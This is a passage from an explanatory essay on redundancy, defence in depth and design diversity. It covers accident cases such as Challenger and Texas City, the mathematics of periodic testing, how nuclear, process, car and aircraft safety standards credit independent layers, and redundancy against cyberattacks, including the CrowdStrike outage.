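Downer illustrates this effect with a calculation for an aircraft that can fly on one engine. The example uses deliberately bad engines, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8 per cent, of which about 2 points come from explosions and 0.8 from both engines stopping. With four, the chance that all of them stop is negligible, but twice as many engines can explode, so the total rises to 3.9 per cent. Sagan reported that Boeing used this kind of analysis, with realistic figures, in choosing two engines for the 777.

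#### Diffused responsibility

Unlike valves, people know when they have backups, and may take less care as a result. In August 2007, American airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Sagan writes in The American Scholar's *On the Brink* that no one had checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would. The aircraft stood on runways for more than 24 hours without the special guards that nuclear weapons require.

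In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects the same cause behind the crash of NASA's Genesis capsule, whose switches were apparently upside down although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. This is unconfirmed, because a mistake can also get past a hundred reviewers if none of them has the right drawing. Norman adds another mechanism to Sagan's, which is that conscientious workers bypass safeguards that slow them down, for example by propping open a locked door.

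#### Bolder operation

Operators may also respond to the extra safety by taking more risk. Sagan applied this to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed a joint in the booster rocket, and the cold at launch stiffened both. The night before, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster, had warned that cold would make the rings less resilient. According to Sagan, quoted at length in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, four senior Thiokol managers wanted to postpone the launch but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring.

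Many people instead blame pressure to keep to the schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed procedures under which NASA had gradually come to accept the risk. The managers' change of mind after the reminder supports Sagan's explanation, though it can't show that the second ring mattered more than the schedule. It also shows how a mistaken belief in independence can create false confidence.

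#### How general are these effects?

Sagan's cases show that each mechanism can occur, but they are all cases in which something went wrong, and nobody compiles a list of the backups that worked.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that no public data showed how strong the effects are, and that Sagan's result depended on an arbitrary assumption. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then the best number, with a combined effectiveness of 84 per cent, and six guards have no effectiveness at all. If each extra guard instead removes 15 per cent of the remaining effectiveness, as Bunn proposed, the best number becomes five, at about 92 per cent, and the decline after that is gentle. If each removes only 5 per cent, the combined figure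 climbs to nearly 100 per cent and stays there. Larger forces may even make individual guards more effective, since a guard who expects to be outgunned may run away. Bunn wanted to settle the question with data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already ran.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that an effect follows from plausible assumptions, but not how often it happens at real sites.

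The table gives a rough idea of how bad a side effect has to be to matter. It uses the plant described at the start, with a disturbance every ten years and layers with a pfd of 0.01.

| Situation | Expected time between accidents |
|---|---|
| One layer | 1,000 years |
| Two layers, all four premises true | 100,000 years |
| The second layer causes an accident of its own every 10,000 years | about 9,100 years |
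| Staff rely on the second layer and let the first become ten times less reliable | 10,000 years |
| One in ten failures of the first layer also disables the second | 10,000 years |
| The last two together | 1,000 years |

Side effects can remove most of the hundredfold gain from a second layer and still leave the plant safer. They become dangerous when the layers also share causes of failure, because the second layer then provides much less gain to offset them. In the last row, adding the second layer makes the plant no safer.

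Perrow's general conclusion is therefore too pessimistic. Dulac and colleagues similarly criticise Perrow for treating redundancy as the only way to improve safety, when many alternatives reduce complexity. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues accept that redundancy can work in simple, loosely coupled systems, but they agree with Perrow that it can raise the risk in complex, tightly coupled ones.

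They give lifeboats as a protection that works without anyone predicting why the ship will sink. But lifeboats can also do harm. Lochbaum compares Fermi 1 to the Eastland, an excursion ship that capsized in Chicago in 1915. Its owners had added lifeboats and rafts after the Titanic disaster, which made an already unstable ship more top-heavy. The lifeboats and the zirconium liners were both simple, but they did harm by affecting the ship's balance and the flow of coolant, which the rest of each system depended on. A designer can look for such connections before installing anything.

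### A failed layer is noticed and restored

The British psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, such as an operator's slip, which have immediate effects, from latent failures, which go unnoticed until something else goes wrong. A badly written procedure or a broken alarm is a latent failure. Downer reports Reason's view that most significant human errors are latent, especially in redundant systems, where a backup hides the consequences. Hardware failures can be latent too. In 1995 the American aviation regulator criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because its second slide, a moving part held in reserve, could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster.

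Reason's picture of this became known as the Swiss cheese model. Each layer is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. The holes open, close and move as equipment breaks and staff repair it. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up and a hazard passes through. The picture explains why a plant can run for years with several broken protections, but it can mislead anyone who assumes the holes move independently, since a tight maintenance budget can open a hole in every slice.

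#### Texas City

BP's Texas City refinery lost several protections in this way on 23 March 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board found that operators restarting a unit had pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without drawing any off. The level gauge covered only the bottom few feet, and it showed the level falling while the tower was filling. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to read.

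The liquid overflowed through the relief valves into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The drum's high-level alarm did not sound either. Liquid erupted from the stack, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary offices close to the unit, and injured 180.

The Texas City unit nominally had several ways to detect an overfilled tower. Workers had reported the faulty gauge and sight glass, but managers went ahead with the start-up anyway. At Fermi 1, instruments had shown abnormally hot coolant in June and August 1966, but staff suspected the instruments were faulty. In both cases people had the information and did not restore the protection. The board traced the neglect at Texas City partly to cost-cutting and underinvestment, which affected all the instruments at once.

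#### What testing is worth

For a protection that sits idle, the usual way to find a hidden failure is a periodic test. Suppose the protection breaks at a constant rate λ, and staff test it at intervals of T and immediately repair whatever they find. Just after a test it works. The chance that it is broken then grows steadily, reaching about λT just before the next test if λT is small. The average is half of that:

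average pfd = λT/2.

A protection that breaks once in 50 years on average and has a yearly test therefore has an average pfd of 0.01.

If two such protections break independently and either one is enough, the chance that both are broken at time t after a test of both is (λt)². The average of this from 0 to T is (λT)²/3. Multiplying the two average pfds gives (λT)²/4, which is too low. Both protections are most likely to be broken just before the next test, so their failures tend to coincide even though neither affects the other. The time since the last test has the same role as the difficulty of a demand in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

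Testing them alternately reverses the effect. If staff test one protection halfway between tests of the other, then when one was last tested a time t ago, the other was last tested t + T/2 ago. The average of λ²t(t + T/2) for t from 0 to T/2 is 5(λT)²/24.

| Arrangement | Average pfd | With λ = 0.02 per year, T = 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| One protection | λT/2 | 0.01 |
| Two, tested together | (λT)²/3 | 0.00013 |
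| Product of the two averages | (λT)²/4 | 0.00010 |
| Two, tested alternately | 5(λT)²/24 | 0.000083 |

Alternate testing cuts the pair's pfd by more than a third without adding tests. It also makes one person less likely to repeat a mistake on both protections in the same shift. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that had trouble with all three engines because mechanics had left the oil seals off every one, as do Dulac and colleagues. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across oceans must use different people when the same maintenance job is done on both engines.

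Whether staff test the protections matters far more than the order in which they test them. If nobody tests them for 25 years, one protection alone has an average probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 0.21 over that time, and the pair has about 0.058. Adding the second protection then reduces the risk less than fourfold, compared with 75-fold when staff test both together every year.

If a yearly test finds only 90 per cent of faults, the undetected faults accumulate, and the single protection's average pfd over 25 years is about 0.034 instead of 0.01. A test may also disable the protection while it runs. If each test takes nine hours, the best interval is about four months, and testing more often raises the pfd.

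### What a designer can secure, and at what cost

The premise that failures are detected promptly is usually the cheapest to secure. Designers can include test points, connect equipment so that a breakdown is apparent, and stagger tests. Prompt detection also requires continuing staff time and, as Texas City shows, a rule that nobody starts the unit while a required instrument is broken. A plant with untested protections should generally spend money on detecting failures before buying another layer.

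Designers can make layers independent against a hazard they have named, but not against every hazard. Raising a generator above flood level is a modest expense in a new plant and a much larger one in an old plant, and some Japanese owners retired older reactors instead of upgrading them. Designers cannot prove, at any expense, that two layers will fail together only once in a million demands.

The risk that a new layer will do harm lies between the two. A designer can ask what happens if each added part breaks loose, gives a false signal or starts by itself. Lochbaum thinks asking this would have prevented the Fermi meltdown, and it takes little effort at the design stage. Applying redundancy everywhere is expensive, and Nuclear Engineering International warns that the added complexity could itself reduce safety. Designers can influence how far operators will relax because a backup exists,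 for example by naming one person responsible for each check, but this depends mostly on the people who run the system.

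## What safety standards require

Designers rarely decide alone how much depth or diversity to include, because regulators and standards bodies determine which protections designers may count in a safety case and, in some sectors, how much credit each one gets. Standards for nuclear power, process plants, cars and aircraft all treat random hardware failure in much the same way, using calculations based on measured failure rates. They differ on how to treat design faults, for which few such rates exist.

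### Nuclear power: the four-point policy

American regulators were worried about common-cause failure before reactors used computers. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission asked manufacturers to search their designs for it, and its general design criteria of 1971 called for functional diversity, or diversity in components, "to the extent practical". Computers made the problem harder, and in 1979 the staff of the NRC, the commission's successor, assessed the computer-based protection system of RESAR-414, a Westinghouse design. They treated control, reactor trip and emergency cooling as successive lines of defence and examined whether one software fault could defeat several of them. An older edition of the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Diversity and Defense-in-Depth* traces the American approach to that assessment. Preckshot's 1994 method grew out of this work.

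In 1993 the commission adopted a policy with four points:

1. Applicants assess the defence in depth and diversity of the proposed system.
2. They analyse each postulated common-mode failure in combination with each event in the plant's accident analysis.
3. If a common-mode failure could disable a safety function, they provide a diverse means of performing the same function or a different one.
4. They give the control room independent and diverse displays and controls, so that operators can start critical safety functions by hand.

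The commission also classed these failures as beyond the design basis, so analysts may use realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions about the plant. But the third point still required a diverse means wherever a failure could disable a safety function, even if the workmanship was good.

In May 2023, the NRC's commissioners approved, with edits, a proposal in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) to accept arguments based on risk, even for plants with no diverse automatic system. Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, an applicant may show that a common-cause failure is reasonably prevented, mitigated, or not significant to the plant's risk, and may rely on measures other than diversity. A diverse means is still required if the failure is significant and the applicant can't show that the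 other measures are adequate.

### How a reviewer applies the policy

The NRC's instructions to reviewers are in *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), better known as Branch Technical Position 7-19, Revision 9. An applicant can rule out a common-cause failure in several ways.

When a design relies on diversity inside the digital system, each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function alone, and the parts may not share a power supply, memory or communications module whose failure could defeat the function. Even a shared maintenance tool counts against the claim of diversity if its failure could affect both parts.

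Another is exhaustive testing, which covers every combination of inputs, every sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. This is practical only for very simple devices. A device with 20 on-off inputs has about a million combinations, which a tester running a million tests per second could try in about a second. At that rate, trying every sequence of three successive combinations would take about 36,500 years.

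Applicants may also propose other techniques, such as a software-independent timer that puts the equipment in a safe state when the computer stops responding. For systems of lower safety significance, a qualitative argument based on design, development quality and operating experience is enough.

If the failure remains possible, the applicant can show that a diverse means would deal with it. This can be ordinary industrial equipment if it is good enough for the conditions, or an operator if there is enough time to act. Alternatively, the applicant can show that the consequences are tolerable. For a disturbance expected during a plant's lifetime, combined with the common-cause failure, the dose from any release must not exceed 10 per cent of the dose guideline, and the coolant boundary must hold.

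Reviewers also consider faults that make safety equipment start when it isn't needed. The NRC warns that a partial start of emergency cooling, with a display that wrongly shows success, may take operators longer to correct than a complete failure to start.

None of this receives a numerical credit. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* states that there was too little experience to give confidence in any figure for the probability of a digital common-cause failure. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, had complained that the guidance pushed analysts to assume a probability of one or close to it. Britain is more willing to use numbers, as the EPR case showed, but limits the reliability that can be claimed for each system.

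### How much diversity is enough

When an assessment shows that a system needs diversity, reviewers can compare the design with the three strategies in NUREG/CR-7007, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission based on practice in reactors abroad and in other industries. NUREG/CR-7007 scores each strategy against 25 possible differences and separates those that designers must add deliberately from those that come with the choice of technology.

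| Strategy | Technologies | Example | Differences to add on purpose | Differences that come with the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Analogue and digital | Sizewell B | 7 | 11 |
| B | Two kinds of digital, such as microprocessors and programmable logic chips | Olkiluoto 3 | 9 | 8 |
| C | Two variants of one kind, such as different microprocessors | Diverse backup shutdown systems | 12 | 2 |

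A second system built from analogue circuits will almost inevitably differ from the first in algorithm, timing and internal structure. An engineer who only switches to another microprocessor could reuse the old program almost unchanged, so Strategy C adds deliberate differences in the algorithms, the software that runs them and the way they represent the function. All three strategies call for different design companies, functions and measured quantities.

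The strategies record what experts and regulators have accepted, but nobody has measured how often systems built to follow them fail together. Revision 9 cautions that the scoring tool that came with them has not been benchmarked and should not be the only evidence of adequate diversity. Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) reported that regulators elsewhere all saw the need for defence in depth and diversity but accepted different methods for showing that a plant had enough.

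### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has been making depth more explicit in its regulations while giving applicants more freedom over how to achieve it. In December 2025, its *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adopting the 2018 edition of an industry standard for safety systems. The 1991 edition then in force had no clause on common-cause failure. The 2018 edition has one, but only the clause's first sentence, which requires designs to address such failures, would bind applicants. The methods that follow would be guidance.

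In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published Part 53, new licensing rules meant to suit any reactor technology. Part 53 defines defence in depth as two or more independent and redundant layers. Its *Defense in depth* clause prohibits exclusive reliance on a single design feature, human action or programme, "no matter how robust", for the events it covers. The clause makes depth compulsory but does not mention diversity, although it would be hard to show that two layers running the same software were independent.

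A broader proposal followed in July 2026. It would let applicants justify departures from the general design criteria, which include the 1971 wording on diversity, without asking for an exemption, provided they maintained adequate defence in depth. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the approach in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), but objected to draft guidance that treats compliance with the existing rules as proof of adequate depth. The committee argued that compliance is adequate proof for large water-cooled reactors, because the rules grew out of their operating experience, but that new designs with unfamiliar coolants may have weaknesses the rules were not written to address. It also noted that the proposed quality requirement for software covers only design-basis conditions, so it would not apply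 to digital equipment that a plant relies on for defence in depth. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman was aiming for commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The IAEA plans a full revision of its design standard, which covers mainly land-based, water-cooled plants (*Document Preparation Profile*, 2025). The revision would extend the standard to transportable plants and those using other coolants, and would keep independence between levels of defence "as far as reasonably practicable".

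### Process plants: layers with a price

Chemical engineers are the most willing to multiply. In layer of protection analysis, which the American Center for Chemical Process Safety set out in a 2001 handbook, an analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often it starts, and multiplies by the pfd of each protection that qualifies as an independent protection layer. To qualify, a protection has to pass three tests:

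- It is effective, meaning that it is fast, large and strong enough to stop this particular accident.
- It is independent of the event that started the scenario and of every other layer already counted.
- It is auditable, so that staff can test it and confirm its pfd.

Suppose a control loop fills a petrol tank and fails once in ten years, letting the tank overflow. The vapour from an overflow has a 0.5 chance of igniting and killing someone. The company tolerates one such death in 100,000 years. It already has three protections that might count towards meeting that limit.

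| Protection | Verdict | pfd credited |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm from the control loop's own level sensor | Not independent, because that sensor may be what failed | None |
| Alarm from a separate level switch, with time for an operator to close the valve | Passes | 0.1 |
| Wall around the tank | Not effective, because it holds the liquid but not the vapour | None |

Without an automatic trip, the expected frequency of a fatal accident is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.005 a year, which is about once in 200 years. The target is 0.00001 a year, so the company needs a trip with a pfd of 0.002 or better. An analyst who wrongly credited the first alarm with 0.1 and the wall with 0.01 would get 0.000005 a year and conclude that the tank needed no trip.

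The method's accuracy depends on how well the analyst checks that the layers are independent, because multiplying their failure probabilities leaves out any shared flaw. If the new trip uses the same model of level switch as the alarm, and a flaw in that model disables both on 1 demand in 1,000, the frequency rises to about 0.00006, six times the target.

Two international standards govern the trip. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. They sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels, each covering a tenfold range of pfd. The tank's trip falls into level 2, which runs from 0.01 down to 0.001.

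For hardware, IEC 61508 offers a scoring method for the beta factor, the share of failures that redundant channels have in common. Engineers score the design on separation, diversity, proven designs, staff training and protection from the environment, and the total gives a beta between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and valves. With a beta of 10 per cent, two level sensors with a pfd of 0.02 each have a joint pfd of about 0.0023, which is too high for the tank even before counting the valve. With a beta of 2 per cent, the joint pfd is about 0.0008. Diversity can therefore lower the calculated pfd, although the points come from engineering judgement.

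IEC 61508 prescribes more rigorous software development methods for each higher safety integrity level, rather than assigning software a failure rate. Two sufficiently independent elements that are each fit for one level can together count as fit for the next level up, but no higher. The 2010 edition also favours programs written from different specifications over programs written from the same one, which is consistent with evidence that separate teams working from the same specification repeat its mistakes.

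Under IEC 61511, designers can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for any one layer in an ordinary control system, however reliable it seems. If the control system caused the event, they can count at most one layer within it, and that layer must be separate from whatever failed. If the safety system, alone or with the control system, would have to reduce risk by a factor of more than 10,000, designers must first reconsider the process and its other protections.

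### Cars: splitting a requirement

ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level from A, the lowest, to D. The level depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. The worst case is rated D, but the level falls to C if at least 90 per cent of drivers could keep control. The driver thus counts as a layer of protection that lowers the level.

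Designers can split a safety requirement between two independent elements, each able to meet it alone. A level D requirement can be split into two at level B, into one at C and one at A, or into one at D and one developed under ordinary quality management. If ordinary quality management counts as zero and levels A to D count as one to four, the two parts always add up to the original level.

Suppose a minibus has an electric sliding door that must not open above walking pace, and this requirement is rated level C. The speed check in the door's computer can be developed to level B if a separate switch, developed to level A, cuts power to the motor when the bus is moving. This works only if the check and the switch are independent. If both read the speed from one sensor, a fault in that sensor could make both fail, so the sensor has to meet level C.

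ISO 26262 requires an analysis of dependent failures before designers can claim to have split a safety requirement between two elements. Running the same software twice does not qualify. The split does not change the targets for random hardware failure, and the two elements must still be integrated at the original integrity level.

Counting two level B programs as equivalent to one level D program is a convention. No experiment has shown that two level B programs fail together as rarely as one level D program fails. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that whether they do would depend heavily on the problem.

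### Aircraft: two kinds of independence

ARP4754B and ARP4761A, which SAE International published in December 2023, describe how to develop aircraft systems and assess their safety. American and European rules require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and engineers calculate whether the hardware also meets the limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They address design mistakes with development assurance levels, which run from E up to A and do not correspond to failure rates. Each higher level requires more checking and more independent review.

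A function whose failure would be catastrophic normally needs level A. Designers can lower some of the levels if two independent things would have to go wrong, and the guides distinguish two kinds of independence. With functional independence, the functions differ, so one mistaken requirement is unlikely to affect both. For example, wheel brakes and thrust reversers can both slow an aircraft. With independent development, the hardware or software differs, so one programming or design mistake is unlikely to affect both.

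| Independence between the two | Levels for the functions | Levels for the hardware and software |
|---|---|---|
| Functions and development | B and B, or A and C | B and B, or A and C |
| Functions only | B and B, or A and C | A for whatever they share |
| Development only | A | B and B, or A and C |
| Neither | A | A |

In each pair marked "A and C", the second member must be at least level C, or higher if its own failure would have worse effects. Splitting the design into more parts doesn't lower the levels again, so the protection against a catastrophe must always include at least one part at level A or two at level B.

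The A330 landing at Taipei shows why the guides cover shared equipment separately. Ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes are different functions, but all three depended on the same flight control computers and were lost together. ARP4761A's common-cause analysis is used to find such links, which can come from shared designs, equipment in the same part of the aircraft, or outside hazards such as fire or a burst tyre.

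### May one good design stand alone?

In all four sectors, the standards do not give full credit to a second protection that shares a sensor, program or power supply with the first, and they limit the credit for diversity. They differ in how they set that limit and in how they treat a design that uses one very well-made system instead of two different ones.

| Sector | What counts as depth | Most that diversity earns | Can one high-quality design be enough? |
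|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, United States | Levels or lines of defence | Removal of a common-cause failure from the analysis | Since 2023, sometimes, with evidence in proportion to the risk |
| Process | Independent protection layers, multiplied | A lower beta, or one safety integrity level | For one trip, usually; for the whole plant, seldom |
| Cars | No formal layers, but credit for the driver | A split into lower levels | Yes, at level D |
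| Aircraft | Combined fail-safe measures, including warnings and crew procedures | Two developments at level B in place of one at A | Yes, at level A, though regulators may ask for more evidence |

The difference also affects how rigorously designers must develop each part. In cars and aircraft, they can develop two independent parts less rigorously than they would a single one. In an American reactor, the main protection system must meet the full nuclear requirements even when it has a diverse backup, and only the backup may be of lower grade.

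NUREG/CR-7007 found that aerospace, aviation, chemical and rail companies had little explicit guidance on diversity and seldom relied on it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributed this to confidence in high-quality practice, limits on weight, power and cost, and acceptance of some risk. The 777 fits this pattern because Boeing chose one carefully developed program with a simpler path that bypasses it.

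There is a good case for relying on the quality of a single design, because a second one takes money from the first, adds connections and can act when it should not. But testing can't rule out a serious fault in a complex program. Aviation partly makes up for this with long service records, and airlines can sometimes correct a rare fault within days, as they did in the A320 recall.

Reactors are few, and their protection systems rarely have to act. Liu and Ma (2026), in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, examined plant records for the NRC to improve estimates of digital reliability and common-cause failure. But calculating a failure rate requires a count of demands or running hours as well as a list of failures. New types of reactor, to which the 2023 policy also applies, have the least operating experience, so an applicant who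 wants to omit the diverse system from one would have the least evidence to support that choice.

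## Protection against deliberate attack

Safety standards for reactors, cars and aircraft deal mainly with accidents, in which nobody chooses the conditions that make a protection fail, as an attacker would. If a program fails on one input in a billion, that input may never turn up in ordinary use, but an attacker can search for it, use it at the worst moment, and then use it on every other machine that runs the same program.

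Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, list other assumptions of safety engineering that may not hold against an attacker. Risk calculations usually multiply the likelihood of a failure by its consequence, as if they were unrelated, but more valuable targets attract more determined attackers. Past records are a weaker guide to break-ins than to accidents, because the chance of a break-in changes when a flaw becomes public or a fix is released. Break-ins can also continue unnoticed, while accidents are usually obvious.

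### Does defeating one copy defeat them all?

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) defend redundancy in security against sceptics who argue that an attacker who can defeat one system can easily defeat a second copy of it. They first argue that probability applies to security even though attackers act deliberately. Attackers do not know everything about the system, and its owner does not know who will attack, when or how. The owner is therefore as uncertain about the next successful intrusion as about the next software failure.

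The owner's probability is often a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency. Vandalism by large crowds leaves plenty of data to extrapolate from, while a single attack by a hostile government leaves almost none. The argument also applies best to new kinds of intrusion, because once attackers know of a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone closes it.

If probability applies, the value of a second copy depends on how strongly its failures correlate with those of the first, as it does for accidents. In security, that correlation depends on the method of attack. Littlewood and Strigini worked through several attacks on the 13 root name servers mentioned earlier. Any one of those servers should be able to keep the service going.

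| Attack | What 13 servers add |
|---|---|
| Physical attack on the buildings | Close to 13 times the effort |
| Guessing a separate, well-chosen password for each server | 13 times the effort |
| Overloading the servers from many hijacked computers | Little, because an attack big enough for one may be big enough for all |
| Exploiting a flaw that all the servers share | Almost nothing |
| Corrupting one server so that it subverts the others | A disadvantage, because there are 13 ways in |

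An invented example shows how much the last row differs from the first two. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of getting into any one server, independently of the rest. The chance of getting into all 13 is negligible, but the chance of getting into at least one is about 12 per cent. The servers therefore protect the service well against an attacker who has to stop all of them, but badly against one who needs to get into only one.

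Sceptics are right that redundancy does not protect against an attack on a flaw that every copy shares, but it can help against password attacks and physical attacks. Against an attacker with few people, placing the copies far apart can protect them better than if the attacks on each copy were independent, because sending people to one site leaves fewer for the others.

### Choosing two intrusion detectors

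An intrusion detector monitors a computer or network for signs of attack. No detector catches every attack, so an organisation may run two and investigate when either raises an alarm. Littlewood and Strigini showed that the two best detectors do not always make the best pair. In the invented example below, half of all attacks use malicious software and half use stolen passwords.

| Detector | Malicious software missed | Stolen passwords missed | All attacks missed |
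|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| B | 4% | 32% | 18% |
| C | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |

A and B are the best two individually. If misses are independent within each kind of attack, A and B together miss 4.8 per cent of attacks, nearly all involving stolen passwords. A and C together miss only about 1.2 per cent, although C is the worst of the three. Multiplying the overall miss rates would give 2.9 per cent for A and B and 3.6 per cent for A and C, wrongly making A and B the better pair.

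A buyer who doubts the independence assumption can use a weaker result from the same paper, which is that for any kind of attack, a pair misses no more than its better member does. A and C therefore miss at most 3.5 per cent of attacks, far fewer than A alone. For A and B the limit is 16 per cent, the same as for A alone, so these figures do not guarantee that B adds anything.

All this assumes a fixed mixture of attacks, but the attackers control the mixture. If they learn that stolen passwords work best and use nothing else, the miss rate for A and B doubles to 9.6 per cent, while the rate for A and C rises only to 1.5 per cent. When attackers can learn, a defender should compare pairs by their miss rates against the kind of attack each handles worst, rather than by their average miss rates.

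That comparison needs test results for each kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini found that the few published tests of detectors mostly gave averages, though one gave results in eight categories. Traffic also affects the results, so the same attack under heavy and light load may need to count as two kinds. Each extra detector costs money, slows the system and adds false alarms for staff to investigate.

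Buyers of security products need studies like the comparison of bugs in four database servers described earlier. The figures from that comparison do not apply directly to deliberate attacks, however, because users came across the bugs by accident and were not searching for an input that would work against two products at once.

### What the security standards ask for

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the main American catalogue of security measures, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Federal agencies select measures, called controls, from it and adapt them. The catalogue has separate entries for defence in depth and diversity.

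In NIST's entry on defence in depth, an organisation places controls in different locations and layers so that an adversary has to overcome several of them. This makes an attack more work and detection more likely, since each barrier that intruders have to work on gives the defenders another chance to notice them before they reach their target. The greater chance of detection has no close equivalent in protection against accidents. NIST also calls for the layers to be coordinated, so that an attack on one does not lock out legitimate users or set off a cascade of alarms.

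Three entries deal with diversity:

- Supplier diversity means buying protections from different companies. Makers of antivirus software, for example, release updates at different times, so one product may recognise a new virus before another does.
- Heterogeneity means using varied technology, so that a method that works against one component is less likely to work against the next. It also helps when someone has tampered with a product before delivery.
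- Design diversity means giving one specification to several developers. As Knight and Leveson's experiment showed, they may still make the same mistakes.

NIST warns that using varied technology adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised settings. According to CSF Tools' reference page *SC-29*, the control requiring such variety is not in the low, moderate or high baselines, the standard sets of controls from which agencies start. An agency that wants varied technology has to add the requirement itself.

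A companion guide, NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, assumes that a skilled adversary may already be inside the system undetected. Its 14 techniques include diversity, redundancy, segmentation and coordinated protection. Segmentation divides a system into parts so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the next, much like fault confinement. Defence in depth falls under coordinated protection and is therefore separate from diversity, which matches the World Nuclear Association's advice to reactor designers. Two of the techniques, unpredictability and deception (such as planting decoy files), work only against adversaries and not against natural hazards such as floods.

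The guide also notes that techniques can interfere with each other. Diversity can strengthen coordinated protection and monitoring, but it can also complicate them, for instance when staff must combine records from products that describe the same event differently. NIST adds that diversity can be "more apparent than real", because different products often rely on the same software libraries and different computers may contain the same chips.

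IEC 62443 is the main international series of security standards for factories and power plants. Designers divide a control system into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which connect the zones. In a chemical plant, the emergency trip system might form one zone, the ordinary controls another and the office network a third, with a filter on each conduit that passes only the messages the plant needs. Each zone has a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 protects against skilled, highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. Security levels describe the strength of the attacker, whereas a safety integrity level gives a range for the probability of failure on demand.

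Zones and conduits provide depth without requiring diversity. If the filters on two successive conduits are the same product, one flaw may open both.

### Monoculture and the CrowdStrike failure

A software monoculture is a large population of computers running the same software. Coffman and Gearhart (2019), in *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience*, compare it to a species without genetic variety, which one disease can wipe out. An attacker who finds one flaw can use it on every machine. If every machine were different, the attacker would have to repeat the work for each target. Coffman and Gearhart expect real diversity to give less protection than this, because attackers gradually learn what the variants have in common, until diversity brings no further benefit.

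Coffman and Gearhart also measured how much some variants have in common. A diversifying compiler, which makes random choices as it translates a program, produced 100 variants of each of a set of standard utilities. They counted the code fragments useful to an attacker that stayed in the same place across a group of variants. When the compiler only reordered the program's functions, 26 per cent of fragments stayed in place in groups of two and about 8 per cent in larger groups. When it reordered individual instructions, the figures were 9 and 3 per cent. Like using different compilers, such diversification does not remove mistakes in the source code. Coffman and Gearhart noted that researchers had no accepted method for judging how well these techniques work.

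The best-known recent failure of a monoculture was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its Falcon software, which watches computers for signs of attack. The file caused a memory error that crashed Windows machines. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company had relied on tests from the previous March. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines were already crashing every time they restarted. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

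TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million devices were affected, under 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Hospitals and airlines still suffered serious disruption. The product's share of computers within each organisation mattered more than its share worldwide. One file could stop many machines that were supposed to back each other up.

Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms. A hospital with a mixture of systems could therefore have kept some services running. But each additional product has its own flaws, and staff have to learn, configure and update it. Suppose a product has a known flaw with no repair available on ten days a year, at random. An organisation that uses it everywhere is exposed on ten days. If it runs a second, equally good product on half of its machines, attackers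 have an opening to stop everything for only about a quarter of a day a year, but an opening to attack at least one machine on about 20 days.

Varied products therefore help organisations most when they fear losing their whole service, and least when they fear the theft of data stored on every machine. An organisation worried mainly about faulty updates can stagger installation instead, which costs less and would also have helped Cloudflare. In August 2025, NIST revised its catalogue to make updates more reliable, adding an entry on finding the cause when one fails. It also added an entry on designing systems to anticipate, withstand, respond to and recover from attacks. The revision left the baselines unchanged, so heterogeneity remains optional (NIST, 2025).

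### Where safety and security conflict

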